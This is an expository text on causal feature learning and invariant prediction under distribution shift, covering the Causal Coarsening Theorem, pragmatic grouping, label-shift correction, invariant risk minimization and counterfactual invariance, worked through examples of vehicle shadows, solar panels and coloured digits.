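Every observational class in the table lies within a single causal class. When this happens, the causal partition is a *coarsening* of the observational one, meaning that we can get it by merging observational classes without splitting any. The Causal Coarsening Theorem says that exceptions are extremely rare. Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, give this version:

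**Theorem.** For all probability distributions with a given causal partition and a given confounding partition, except a set of measure zero, the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational partition.

The *confounding partition* groups pictures that are equally likely under every setting of the hidden variables. "Measure zero" means that a distribution picked at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being an exception.

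The theorem greatly reduces the number of pictures an experimenter has to test. The experimenter can use ordinary data to sort pictures into observational classes, then choose one picture from each class and measure its effect by manipulation. The other pictures in the class should have the same effect. In the example, testing four pictures is enough, although the experimenter has to repeat each test to estimate a probability.

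Replacing 0.3 with 0.4 produces an exception. The observed probabilities become 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, so pictures with only a vertical bar and pictures with only a horizontal bar form one observational class. Manipulation gives a probability of 0.3 without a horizontal bar and 0.7 with one, so this class contains pictures from both causal classes. An experimenter who tested one picture and applied the result to the whole class would assign the wrong effect to half of it.

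This exception requires H1 and the horizontal bar to have exactly equal effects, but nearly equal effects also cause problems. If the number were 0.39, the two observed probabilities would be 0.49 and 0.50. That difference would reach two standard errors only with about 20,000 pictures of each kind, and with less data a clustering program could easily merge the classes. Kinney and Watson (2020) add in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* that the theorem is significant only for someone who accepts this way of measuring how common the exceptions are.

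In their original theorem, Chalupka and colleagues held the observational partition fixed instead, and claimed that almost all distributions with that partition obey the rule. This can't be true in general, because the weights differ, so giving two pictures equal observed probabilities doesn't make their manipulated probabilities equal. In the bar example, putting "vertical only" and "horizontal only" in the same class requires the two effects to be equal, and every such distribution breaks the rule. They published a corrected theorem in 2017, after a reviewer pointed out an error.

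### The spurious correlate

When the causal partition is a coarsening, a second variable can record what C leaves out. The *spurious correlate*, S, distinguishes the observational classes within each causal class. In the bar example, it is whether the picture has a vertical bar. Chalupka and colleagues prove two things about C and S:

- Together they hold all the information that the picture contains about T, so P(T | I) = P(T | C, S).
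- Any other variable X with P(T | I) = P(T | X) has at least as much entropy as C and S together. *Entropy* is the average number of bits needed to record a variable's value.

The four classes are equally likely in the example, so C and S take 2 bits, however many pixels the picture has.

To intervene on C, an experimenter has to find a picture with the new value of C and the old value of S. Such a picture can be hard to find, and sometimes none exists, because the same pixels may determine both C and S. For example, C might be a picture's average brightness and S the presence of certain shapes.

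C can also carry non-causal information, so the name "spurious correlate" suggests a cleaner separation than the definitions provide. Suppose a picture is either all white (I = 0) or all black (I = 1), a fair hidden coin H matches it 90% of the time, and P(T = 1) = 0.1 + 0.4I + 0.3H. The probability that T = 1 is 0.77 when we observe a black picture, but only 0.65 when we make the picture black. For white pictures, the probabilities are 0.13 and 0.25. The observational and causal partitions have the same two classes, so S has nothing left to distinguish and all the extra predictive information is in C.

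### Learning from altered pictures

Chalupka and colleagues also trained networks to alter pictures. A *manipulator* takes a picture and looks for the most similar one that belongs to a different causal class. The experimenters then show the result to the person or system whose behaviour they are studying, add the response to the training data, and retrain the network.

The first test used computer-generated images of bars, with random noise in about 3% of the pixels. The network had a single hidden layer of 100 units. At first, almost 40% of its alterations failed to change the visual cause. After 20 rounds only about 6% failed, and the network had learned to add or remove horizontal bars and leave vertical ones alone. The first round already used causal labels that the experimenters had derived with the theorem, so besides correct labels for ordinary pictures, the network needed training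 data on how the behaviour responded to unusual ones.

The second experiment used handwritten digits, with human annotators as the perceiving system. Ten networks each tried to turn 1,000 pictures into a particular digit or make them stop looking like it. In every round, 200 online annotators judged 250 pictures each, which gave five opinions on each of the 10,000 pictures, and the majority decided the label. As training went on, the networks made fewer mistakes but changed the pictures more. Apparently, altering a few pixels did not fool the annotators, so the networks had to redraw whole strokes.

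These are small tests on simple pictures. They show that the method can find a cause when the experimenters can keep asking the perceiver for new answers. Working from existing data alone is harder. *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation* (Chalupka, 2017) describes a climate application that rediscovered a known mechanism, but only as a "viable causal hypothesis", since nobody could change the winds to test it.

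### An annotator's label as the target

The method assumes that the target comes after the picture and that nothing in the picture represents it. These assumptions rule out targets that cause features of the picture, such as the vehicle that casts a shadow in case A. They suit an annotator's tag, because the annotator looks at the picture before choosing it. Chalupka and colleagues regard standard collections of labelled pictures as causal data already, because people assigned the labels in an experimental setting.

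Handwritten digits illustrate the disagreement that Lange and Kording noted over whether categories cause the data or the data cause the categories. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes both views and a third, that hidden variables cause both the image and the label. The first two views can each be true of a different target. The digit the writer had in mind caused the marks on the page, and the marks caused a reader to report a digit. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) includes both targets in its graph, as a true class that causes the features and a label that somebody assigns based on those features. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the picture is an X-ray but the label comes from a biopsy, so no change to the X-ray would change the label.

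Suppose the target is the tag "vehicle", and annotators judge only by a car's outline. Painting out a shadow never changes their answer, so versions of a picture with and without the shadow belong to the same causal class. The shadow is irrelevant to this target even if the car casts it, and even though it would be good evidence of a car that the annotators had missed.

The shadow isn't a spurious correlate either. If the annotators know nothing about the scene except what they see in the picture, no hidden variable affects both the picture and the tag. The tag then has the same probabilities whether a picture is observed or produced, so the two partitions coincide. A network may still rely on the shadow if shadows and outlines nearly always occur together in its training pictures. The shadow doesn't matter under the definition, but stopping the network from using it requires altered pictures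 or some other constraint on the network.

The shadow becomes a spurious correlate if the annotators have other information. Suppose they can tell the camera site from the file name, a fifth of the pictures come from the site with the mast, and they know this site is busy. They ignore the mast's shadow, but tag a certain blurred shape as a vehicle 70% of the time if the picture comes from that site and 40% of the time otherwise. Blurred pictures with the shadow then get the tag 70% of the time and those without it 40%. But if somebody adds or removes the shadow without regard to the file name, the probability of the tag is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46 with or without the shadow.

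Now suppose the annotators can't see the file name but recognize the site by the mast's shadow. Painting out the shadow makes them less likely to tag a blurred shape as a vehicle, so the shadow is part of the visual cause. A network that learned C perfectly would copy their habit and be too likely to tag blurred shapes as vehicles on a quiet road with a mast.

In all of these cases, the method counted a cue as relevant exactly when changing it would change a person's answer, so the relevant cues depended on human judgement even though nobody listed them in advance. This suits a system meant to reproduce that person's judgement. For a system meant to find vehicles, the method identifies the cues annotators use but does not show whether they are right to use them.

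### Grouping by what an agent wants

Kinney and Watson accept the basic approach but think the groups should also depend on someone's interests. Their example concerns smoking and age at death. Each cell of the table gives a made-up probability, followed in brackets by the value (*utility*) that a particular agent places on that outcome. The last column gives the total after multiplying each probability by its utility.

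| | Dies before 50 | Dies at 50–69 | Dies at 70–89 | Dies at 90 or later | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes Marlboro | 0.026 (−950) | 0.25 (1100) | 0.698 (2100) | 0.026 (2150) | 1772.00 |
| Smokes another brand | 0.024 (−990) | 0.25 (1050) | 0.702 (2050) | 0.024 (2145) | 1729.32 |
| Doesn't smoke | 0.001 (−1000) | 0.05 (1000) | 0.948 (2000) | 0.001 (2050) | 1947.05 |

Causal feature learning puts Marlboro and other brands in separate categories because their probabilities differ by a few thousandths. Kinney and Watson object that for many practical purposes only the distinction between smokers and non-smokers matters.

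They also object to how the method groups effects, a step that *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) added to the theory. The method groups two effects together if, for every cause, both are equally likely. In each row of the table, dying before 50 is as likely as dying at 90 or later, so the method combines them into one outcome, though hardly anyone would regard them as equivalent.

Kinney and Watson's alternative, *pragmatic causal feature learning*, groups two causes together if both give the agent the highest available expected utility or if neither does. It groups two effects together if the agent values them equally whatever the cause. It therefore combines the two kinds of smoking, since not smoking is better than either, and separates early death from late death. Kinney and Watson prove a counterpart of the coarsening theorem for grouping causes.

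They then ran both methods on 10,000 simulated cases in which the cause and the effect could each be −2, −1, 1 or 2. The original method combined the causes −1 and 1, which had the same observed probabilities. The pragmatic method combined −2 and 2, which both had an expected utility of about 2.25, and kept −1 and 1 separate because their expected utilities were about 4.5 and 7.5.

A test on real data used 13,140 weeks of winds and sea temperatures in the equatorial Pacific. The original method found four wind patterns, including a westerly one associated with El Niño and an easterly one associated with La Niña. Kinney and Watson ran their method for an agent who strongly preferred temperatures near 26°C, and the only distinct wind pattern the method found was an extreme version of the westerly one.

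### Can the grouping be free of purposes?

Kinney and Watson anticipate the objection that their method makes discovery trivial because it "regurgitates the interests of an arbitrary agent" and reveals nothing about the system. They reply that scientific discovery is itself goal-directed.

The smoking example gives the objection some force. If the agent enjoyed Marlboro much more, so that every utility in its row were 200 higher, Marlboro's expected utility would rise to 1972, the highest of any option. The method would then group the other brands with not smoking, even though the health effects hadn't changed. The grouping also depends on which options are available, and it never has more than two groups. If not smoking were impossible, Marlboro would be in a group of its own. If the agent could also drink poison, the method would group that with the inferior kinds of smoking.

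One agent can use these groups to decide what to choose, but they are of little use to another. An insurer who wanted to know how smoking affects early deaths would have to go back to the table of probabilities. So it seems better to record the effects and let each user simplify the record than to build one user's preferences into it.

The original method's grouping of effects can also be defended. It groups death before 50 with death after 90 because, if we know that someone died at one of those ages, learning which gives no further information about whether they smoked. This doesn't mean the two outcomes are equally good. They are equivalent for studying smoking, but might not be for studying another cause.

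Chalupka's position falls somewhere between the two. He rejects the idea of a "uniquely true taxonomy" and calls large-scale variables task-specific. But he also says that a causal relation has a "ground-truth" level of detail, and that total cholesterol is coarser than that level. The two claims are compatible if people first choose the cause and effect to study, and the probabilities then determine the groups.

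Requiring strictly equal probabilities is rarely practical, however. The pigeon, for example, pecks slightly less often at crimson than at scarlet. We could combine Marlboro with other brands, without mentioning utilities, by ignoring differences in probability below 0.005, but we would usually choose that threshold for some purpose.

Recent extensions of the method face the same choice. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, replace a picture or other input X with a summary Z, and choose Z to minimize

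I(X; Z) − β I_c(Y | do(Z)).

The first term is how much information the summary keeps about X. I_c, the *causal information gain*, is how much setting Z reduces uncertainty about the effect Y, on average. The shortest summary that keeps all of X's control over Y is the causal partition.

β is the weight the user gives to control. Suppose the four kinds of barred picture are the only pictures. Recording whether a picture has a horizontal bar takes 1 bit and provides about 0.12 bits of control, so keeping that record is better than keeping nothing only if β is above about 8.3. Below that, the horizontal bar isn't worth recording in full, even though it is the only feature that affects the behaviour.

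Huang and colleagues extend the theory to continuous outcomes by dividing them into bins. The choice of bins can change the groups. If one shadow reduces a solar panel's output to 200 watts and another to 240, a bin from 150 to 250 watts puts the shadows in the same group, while a boundary at 220 watts separates them.

Huang and colleagues applied the method to a well-known study of job training, and chose to sort the participants into two, three or four groups. Trained and untrained people under 20 tended to land in the same group, which suggested that training made little difference to their earnings. An ordinary regression also indicated that older participants gained more. Huang and colleagues stress that such a conclusion requires random assignment. Otherwise, the groups may reflect who chose to be trained.

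In a newspaper experiment with 3,347 people, they replaced characteristics such as age and voting history with membership of the groups. The original analysis had estimated that free copies of either the *Washington Post* or the *Washington Times* made readers more liberal, though not significantly. With the groups, the estimated effect of the more conservative *Times* changed direction. The change may be noise, but it gives little assurance that the groups keep everything that matters.

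Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to video in *QCC-WM*. Their model predicts ultrasound images after a series of shifts and rotations, and groups parts of the image based partly on their predicted responses to those actions. On a standard measure of visual difference, its four-step predictions had 49% less error than those of the best competing model. The authors caution that consistent predictions do not guarantee that the groups respond consistently to interventions. The result is good evidence that such groups help with prediction, but much weaker evidence that they are causes.

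People's purposes can also matter through the actions they consider. Changing a picture to one exact set of pixels is unambiguous, but "add a shadow" is as ambiguous as "raise total cholesterol". Simoes and colleagues therefore need to specify how often each low-level change occurs when someone sets the summary, and in practice they treat all the changes as equally likely. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) also allows for such a distribution, and notes that high-level descriptions are often meant to leave out rare cases. If almost every shadow that occurs in use is soft, a description that is wrong about very sharp shadows may be good enough.

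Even the direction of causation between coarse variables can depend on the available actions. In an example from *Phenomenological Causality* (2022), X₁ affects Y₁ and Y₂ affects X₂, and the coarse variables are the average of the two Xs and the average of the two Ys. Someone who can change only X₁ will find that the average X affects the average Y, while someone who can change only Y₂ will find the reverse. Both are right about the effects of their own actions, even though they agree on how the small-scale variables affect one another.

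## Causal direction and cues that hold across environments

A system that recognizes an object in a photograph usually has to infer a cause from its effect. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) contrast this anticausal prediction with *causal prediction* in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. In causal prediction, the input causes the target, as shade lowers the output of a solar panel (case C). They argue that the direction affects which changes a system can keep working under and how designers can correct for them.

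### A fixed mechanism and a changing base rate

For a cause C and an effect E, probability theory allows two ways of splitting the same joint distribution:

P(C, E) = P(C) P(E | C) = P(E) P(C | E).

Schölkopf and colleagues assume that only the first split separates two independent parts of the world. P(C) is the *base rate*, or how often the cause occurs, and P(E | C) describes the mechanism that turns causes into effects. If one changes, there is no reason to expect the other to change. For example, a new bypass may take most vehicles off a road, but the remaining ones block sunlight as before. P(C | E) depends on both parts, so it can change when either does.

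In causal prediction, the system needs only the mechanism. If it has learned how shade affects a panel's output, that relation should still hold at a site with more shade, though Schölkopf and colleagues add that a rule fitted to limited data may be inaccurate for amounts of shade that were rare in training. In anticausal prediction, the system needs P(C | E), the probability of the cause given the effect, which depends on how common the cause is. This is why a dark patch was weaker evidence of a vehicle on quiet roads.

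Causal direction also determines whether unlabelled data can help. How often panels are in shade gives no information about what shade does to them, but the number of shadows on a road does give information about the number of vehicles. Schölkopf and colleagues reanalysed results from three earlier studies and found support for their hypothesis that extra unlabelled inputs help only when the prediction does not run from cause to effect.

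### One set of figures, two kinds of shadow

In an example with invented numbers, half the training pictures contain a vehicle. A shadow appears in 90% of the pictures with a vehicle and 10% of those without, so a picture with a shadow has a 0.9 probability of containing a vehicle. "Shadow" here means the kind a vehicle casts to its side in direct sun, not the dark gap underneath, which remains visible under cloud.

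| Conditions | Probability of a vehicle if there is a shadow | Probability of a vehicle if there is no shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Case A, vehicles in only 10% of pictures | 0.5 | about 0.01 |
| Case A, under cloud | No shadows appear | 0.5 |
| Case B, after the mast starts moving between sites | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In case A, where the vehicle casts the shadow, a shadow is nine times as likely with a vehicle as without one, so seeing a shadow multiplies the odds of a vehicle by nine. In training, the odds go from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 0.9. If only 10% of pictures contain vehicles, the odds go from 1:9 to 1:1, a probability of 0.5. If the detector still outputs 0.9, its estimate is much too high, but the cue remains useful because it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.5.

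Nobody has to label the new pictures to make this correction. If a proportion p of them contain vehicles, the proportion with shadows is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

If 18% of the new pictures have shadows, p must be 0.1. With 1,000 pictures, the standard error of this estimate is about 1.5 percentage points. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) applies the same idea to the outputs of any classifier. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, as long as its table of error rates is invertible. In the example, the table is invertible unless shadows are equally common with and without vehicles.

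*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) improves such estimates with a method that consistently beat the leading alternative on two standard image datasets. All these methods assume that each cause's effects keep the same distribution. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes this assumption as reasonable for anticausal problems, as when diseases cause symptoms or objects cause sensory observations.

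The assumption fails when the sky is overcast. Suppose half the pictures still contain vehicles, but none of the vehicles casts a shadow. When there is no shadow, the detector still gives a 0.1 probability that a vehicle is present, but the correct probability is now 0.5. The physics hasn't changed, but the detector's rule doesn't account for lighting, so the detector should use this cue only in sunlight.

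Trying to correct the base rate here would do harm. With no shadows at all, the formula gives p = −0.125, which is impossible, so the designer can at least see that something is wrong. But if half the pictures come from cloudy days, 25% of all the pictures have shadows, and the formula gives a plausible 19% when the true figure is 50%.

In case B, suppose half the training pictures come from a busy site, where a mast casts a shadow in every picture, and half come from a quiet site with no shadows. Vehicles appear in 90% of the pictures from the busy site and 10% of those from the quiet one, so all the training figures are the same as in case A. The company then starts moving the mast between the sites, with equal time at each, so the shadow no longer gives any information about vehicles.

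If the mast stays at the quiet site permanently, the shadow becomes evidence that there is no vehicle, and a detector that answers "vehicle" when it finds a shadow is wrong nine times out of ten. Correcting the base rate doesn't help, because half the pictures still contain vehicles. Half the pictures also still contain shadows, so counting shadows wouldn't reveal the change.

A cue worth using and a cue worth dropping can thus produce the same training data, so no algorithm given only these data can tell the two cues apart, even with unlimited pictures.

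*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) says that designers can often partly correct for changes in label frequency, but that standard methods offer no guarantee when the relation between inputs and labels, P(Y | X), changes. In the shadow example, though, P(vehicle | shadow) falls from 0.9 to 0.5 both when vehicles become rarer and when the mast moves, so a designer has to know why it fell to know whether a correction is possible.

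### Comparing environments

One way to get more information is to collect data from several environments and look for relations that hold in all of them. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, developed a method for doing this with separately measured variables. It relies on the fact that if we know all the direct causes of a target, the target's distribution given those causes stays the same when we intervene on anything except the target itself. The method has three steps:

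1. List every subset of the candidate variables, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, test whether the target has the same relation to it in every environment.
3. Keep only the variables that belong to every subset that passes.

Suppose the target is a solar panel's output, and the candidates are the light reaching the cells and the reading on a meter. One site is sunnier and has a less accurate meter. The relation between light and output is the same at both sites, but the relation between reading and output differs. Only the subset containing light alone passes, so the method identifies light as a cause.

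If the sites are too similar, many subsets pass, perhaps including the empty one, and the method identifies no causes. Peters and colleagues made it this cautious to limit the probability of naming a false cause.

The method is less suitable for photographs because single pixels are not meaningful variables, and a vehicle's causes may not be in the picture. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, point out that if the target causes all the inputs, a predictor that uses only the target's causes has no inputs to use.

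### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that could find stable features in raw pixels. In invariant risk minimization (IRM), a network computes a representation Φ of the input, and a classifier w turns the representation into an answer. Let R^e be the average loss in environment e. The objective is to

minimize Σ R^e(w ∘ Φ) over the training environments,

subject to w being the best possible classifier for Φ in each of them.

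Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization, has no such condition. If the probability of a vehicle given the mast's shadow is 0.9 in one environment and 0.7 in another, no single classifier based on the shadow alone can be the best in both. The condition therefore excludes a representation that consists only of the shadow.

This problem is hard to solve exactly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty. They fix w at 1 and minimize

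Σ [ R^e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w R^e(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

The gradient measures whether scaling the network's output up or down would reduce the loss in that environment. A network that is overconfident in one environment and underconfident in another therefore receives a penalty, weighted by λ.

They tested the method on coloured pictures of handwritten digits. The label was 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9, but they flipped it at random in a quarter of cases, so shape predicted the label with at most 75% accuracy. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of pictures in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test pictures.

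| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM performed almost as well as the network that had no access to colour, although nobody had specified that it should ignore colour. But the test suits IRM in one respect, because the experimenters generated the label from the digit and the colour from the label. The stable cue, the digit, is therefore a cause of the label, and the unstable cue, colour, is an effect of it. In ordinary anticausal recognition, both cues would be effects of the label.

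*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes a similar test in which the label had no causes in the graph. IRM did no better than ordinary training with either of two ways of dividing the training data into environments. Networks trained on grey pictures worked perfectly, so the shapes contained enough information to predict the label.

Changing base rates create a further problem for IRM. Suppose vehicles appear in half the pictures in one environment and a tenth in another. In case A, the probability of a vehicle given a shadow is then 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so IRM's condition excludes the shadow. It also excludes the vehicle's outline, for the same reason, unless the outline identifies vehicles perfectly. According to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classifiers, the method's success depends on spurious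 correlations varying between the training environments while task-relevant relationships stay the same. Here the task-relevant relationships vary too, and the detector needs a corrected base rate rather than fewer cues.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, avoid the word "spurious" for a related reason. Researchers had begun to apply the word to any feature that correlates with the label but doesn't cause it. That would include a vehicle's shadow, even though the vehicle causes the shadow.

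### Counterfactual invariance

A designer who already knows which property should not matter can try to remove its influence directly. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call this property Z. They write X(z) for the input as it would have been if Z had been z. They call a predictor f *counterfactually invariant* when changing Z alone never changes its output, so that

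f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), whatever values z and z′ take.

If Z is the presence of a mast, the detector has to give the same answer for a scene whether or not the mast is in it. This method can use data from a single environment, but someone has to choose Z and record it or something closely related to it.

Nobody can photograph the same moment both with and without the mast, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that ordinary data can test. The right condition depends on the causal structure:

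- If the target causes the input, the predictor's output must be independent of Z among cases with the same target value.
- If the input causes the target, and a common cause links Z to the target, the output must be independent of Z overall.

The mast example shows what happens if a designer picks the wrong test. A perfect vehicle detector labels 90% of pictures with the mast and 10% of those without it as "vehicle". It passes the first test because it finds every vehicle and raises no false alarms at either site, but it fails the second, which it could pass only by making mistakes.

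Veitch and colleagues found the same effect in experiments with BERT, a language model. In one, the model predicted the scores of clothing reviews, and they altered common words in a way that correlated with the scores, for example by changing "the" to "thexxxxx". They then reversed the alterations to see how often the predictions changed. With a penalty based on the right condition, 1.4% of predictions changed. With a penalty based on the wrong condition, the lowest figure was 2.8%, and the model that achieved it was much less accurate. In another experiment, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to the property it was supposed to ignore.

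However, passing the right test doesn't prove invariance, because the tests compare distributions while the definition concerns individual inputs. For example, removing the mast could raise the detector's score for some pictures and lower it for others, yet leave the overall distribution of scores unchanged.

### Why several environments may not be enough

Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed IRM in a model where some features have a fixed relation to the label and others, called *environmental features*, have one that varies between environments. They assumed unlimited data from each environment, so that any failure would be due to the objective itself. They proved that when the observations are a linear function of the features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more training environments than environmental features, apart from some exceptional cases. With the same number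 or fewer, the solution relies on environmental features.

This happens because unstable cues can combine into something that looks stable. Suppose a system gives each picture one score for the mast's shadow and another for a road sign. The table shows the average scores when a vehicle is present. Without a vehicle, the averages are the negatives of these, and each score has a variance of 1.

| | Shadow score | Sign score | Sum |
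|---|---|---|---|
| First site | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Second site | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Third site | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Neither score alone has a stable relation to vehicles, but their sum does at the first two sites. The same classifier is best for the sum at both sites, so the sum meets IRM's condition. Adding the third site rules the sum out, because no weighted sum of the two scores has the same relation to vehicles at all three. But real photographs may have far more than two environmental features, and few collections have that many environments.

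The results for non-linear functions are worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features near the training data and the ordinary rule everywhere else. When there are many environmental features, almost no training pictures fall outside that region near the training data, so the penalty is tiny. But nearly all pictures from a sufficiently different environment do. If the environmental correlations are reversed there, the predictor gets almost everything wrong. They prove that such a predictor can satisfy the objective almost perfectly, but not that training will find it.

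There have been several replies. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) describes work from 2021 showing that, under certain assumptions, invariance works better if the representation must also keep as little information as possible. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a different condition called MRI. In one version of the coloured-digit test, the test loss was 0.73 with ordinary training, 0.69 or 0.47 with IRM, and 0.40 or 0.29 with MRI; the IRM and MRI losses depended on the optimization procedure. Guessing gives a loss of about 0.69, so the IRM run with that loss had apparently learned nothing useful.

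More realistic tests have been less encouraging. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that most methods did about as well as ordinary training on the WILDS data sets, although its own method outperformed ordinary training on almost all of them. Arjovsky and colleagues had anticipated one reason ordinary training might do well. If the target is an annotator's tag, and annotators everywhere judge pictures the same way, the relation between pictures and tags is already stable.

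### Who chooses the environments and the valid changes

Comparing environments can expose an unstable cue only if the cue's relation to the target varies between them. If every training site has a mast beside a busy road, the mast's shadow looks as dependable a cue as a wheel. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point about IRM in general and concludes that the results depend on how researchers design the environments.

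Arjovsky and colleagues note that splitting a collection at random doesn't help, because both halves have the same distribution. The standard practice of shuffling data can even destroy useful differences. The makers of MNIST, a popular set of handwritten digits, shuffled pictures from different writers to make the training and test sets similar, which removed the information about what stays the same from one writer to another.

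Splitting by an arbitrary variable can also be misleading. If someone splits solar-panel records by whether output was above 150 watts, the relation between shade and output will differ between the two groups, even though the panels all work the same way.

Researchers also have to decide what should stay the same across environments. In one of Arjovsky and colleagues' examples, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. These could be the light falling on a solar panel, the panel's output and a meter's reading of that output, in suitable units. The light has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, as does the combined effect of the other influences on output. The meter's error has a variance of 1 in both.

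IRM looks for a prediction rule whose best coefficients are the same in every environment. Predicting the output from the light gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments, while predicting it from the meter gives about 0.95 and 0.98, so IRM chooses the light. Another method, *risk extrapolation*, penalizes differences in average loss between environments. Predicting from the light gives a mean squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Using the meter reading itself as the prediction gives an error of 1 in both, so requiring equal errors means choosing the meter.

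*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers the possible combinations of varying factors in this kind of example. If only the meter's error varies, requiring equal errors across environments favours the light. If the other influences on output vary too, no linear rule has equal errors. The meter is far more accurate where meters are reliable, but a designer who expects some meters to break should prefer the light.

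The theorems also cover only some changes to the world. Arjovsky and colleagues call an intervention *valid* if it creates no causal loops, leaves the target's average given its direct causes unchanged, and keeps the remaining variance within a finite range. If a vehicle detector's causal graph contains no causes of vehicles, the second condition means that the proportion of pictures with vehicles can't change. Less traffic on the road therefore counts as an invalid intervention, although it is one of the most ordinary changes the detector will encounter. Veitch and colleagues' guarantee also requires each label's frequency to stay the same.

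Such restrictions are reasonable in a theorem, since no predictor can cope with every possible change. But the "valid" changes here are those the theorem covers, and a designer needs to know which changes are likely. Veitch and colleagues likewise say that whether a dependence is spurious is a "problem-specific judgement". For instance, using a film's genre to predict how favourable a review is may be reasonable in one application but not in another.

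### Does discarding unstable cues waste information?

*Against All Likelihood* (2026) defends invariance on philosophical grounds. Frequency is a poor guide to truth, since a language model's training text could repeat "The capital of France is Berlin" endlessly without making it true. Agreement between different channels of information is a better guide. The paper describes IRM as discarding every correlation that is specific to an environment. A vehicle detector would therefore discard shadows because they disappear under cloud, even if it could easily check the weather.

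Counterfactual invariance can also discard too much. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best counterfactually invariant predictor may leave out information that is useful in every environment. In their example, a system predicts how helpful readers will find a product review, and the designers want it to ignore the reviewer's sentiment. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which really are more helpful. A predictor that is invariant to sentiment can't use the extra detail, because sentiment affects how much detail a reviewer includes.

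*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) presents a way to keep an unstable cue and relearn its meaning in each new environment without labels. Suppose a vehicle's outline gives the right answer 75% of the time, both with and without a vehicle, and nobody knows what the mast's shadow means at the new sites. Let q be the probability that a picture with the shadow contains a vehicle. The outline detector will then answer "vehicle" for a proportion

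0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.5q

of the pictures with the shadow. If it does so for 30% of them, q is 0.1, and the shadow has become good evidence that there is no vehicle. An imperfect detector can thus teach the system to use a cue that is more accurate than the detector itself.

The paper tested this on artificial data where both cues were effects of the target. The stable cue was right 75% of the time. The unstable cue was right 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Ordinary training scored 9.9% on the test and IRM scored 74.9%. The new method scored 89.2%, close to the maximum of 90%, because a cue that is wrong 90% of the time is right 90% of the time once the system reverses it.

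The gains on real images were smaller. When the unfamiliar environment consisted of sketches, accuracy rose from 65.4% with ordinary training to 71.8%. On a medical data set, all the methods performed similarly once the researchers tuned them properly.

This approach needs at least one informative cue whose relation to the target is stable. Its proof also assumes that the two cues are independent once we know whether a vehicle is present. That would be false if the mast's shadow made outlines harder to detect. However, the method still scored 88.6% on artificial data that broke this assumption.

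Jiang and Veitch's method also separates stable and unstable features, but uses a few labelled examples from the new environment to relearn the unstable ones. It assumes that the target causes the input. When *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* tested it on data with a different structure, its accuracy was 43.5%, compared with 69.6% for IRM. Getting the causal direction wrong can therefore be worse than using a method that assumes less about the direction. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't require an explicit causal graph and proves limits on how much its performance can drop in new environments. But this method is also designed for problems where labels cause features, so someone still has to judge whether they do.

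A more ambitious option is to model the causal mechanism. *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf, 2018) suggests searching through possible causes for one that would produce the observed input. To classify a picture of a cat, for example, a system could render many objects from many angles until one rendering matches the picture. If there are finitely many possible causes and the model of the mechanism is correct and deterministic, trying them all will find a cause that fits.

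A vehicle detector could similarly compare the picture with rendered scenes that include vehicles, masts, sun and cloud. A missing shadow would then be evidence against a vehicle only in scenes where the sun was out, so nobody would have to classify shadows in general as stable or unstable. However, the search could be very slow, the renderer would have to be accurate, and several scenes might fit the same picture. Kilbertus and colleagues suggest using an ordinary trained network to propose likely causes and the causal model to check them.

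### What the mathematics can and cannot settle

Once someone has specified a causal graph and the changes that may occur, they can work out mathematically whether correcting the base rate is enough, which test of invariance to use, and whether the training environments could expose an unstable cue. Even a rough graph can help. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) acknowledges that causal graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, but finds that just knowing whether a prediction is causal or anticausal helps in choosing a strategy.

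The list of possible changes can't come from mathematics. Jiang and Veitch note that for any predictor, someone could construct an environment where it does badly. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares this to the no-free-lunch theorems, with causal assumptions as the prior knowledge that learning requires.

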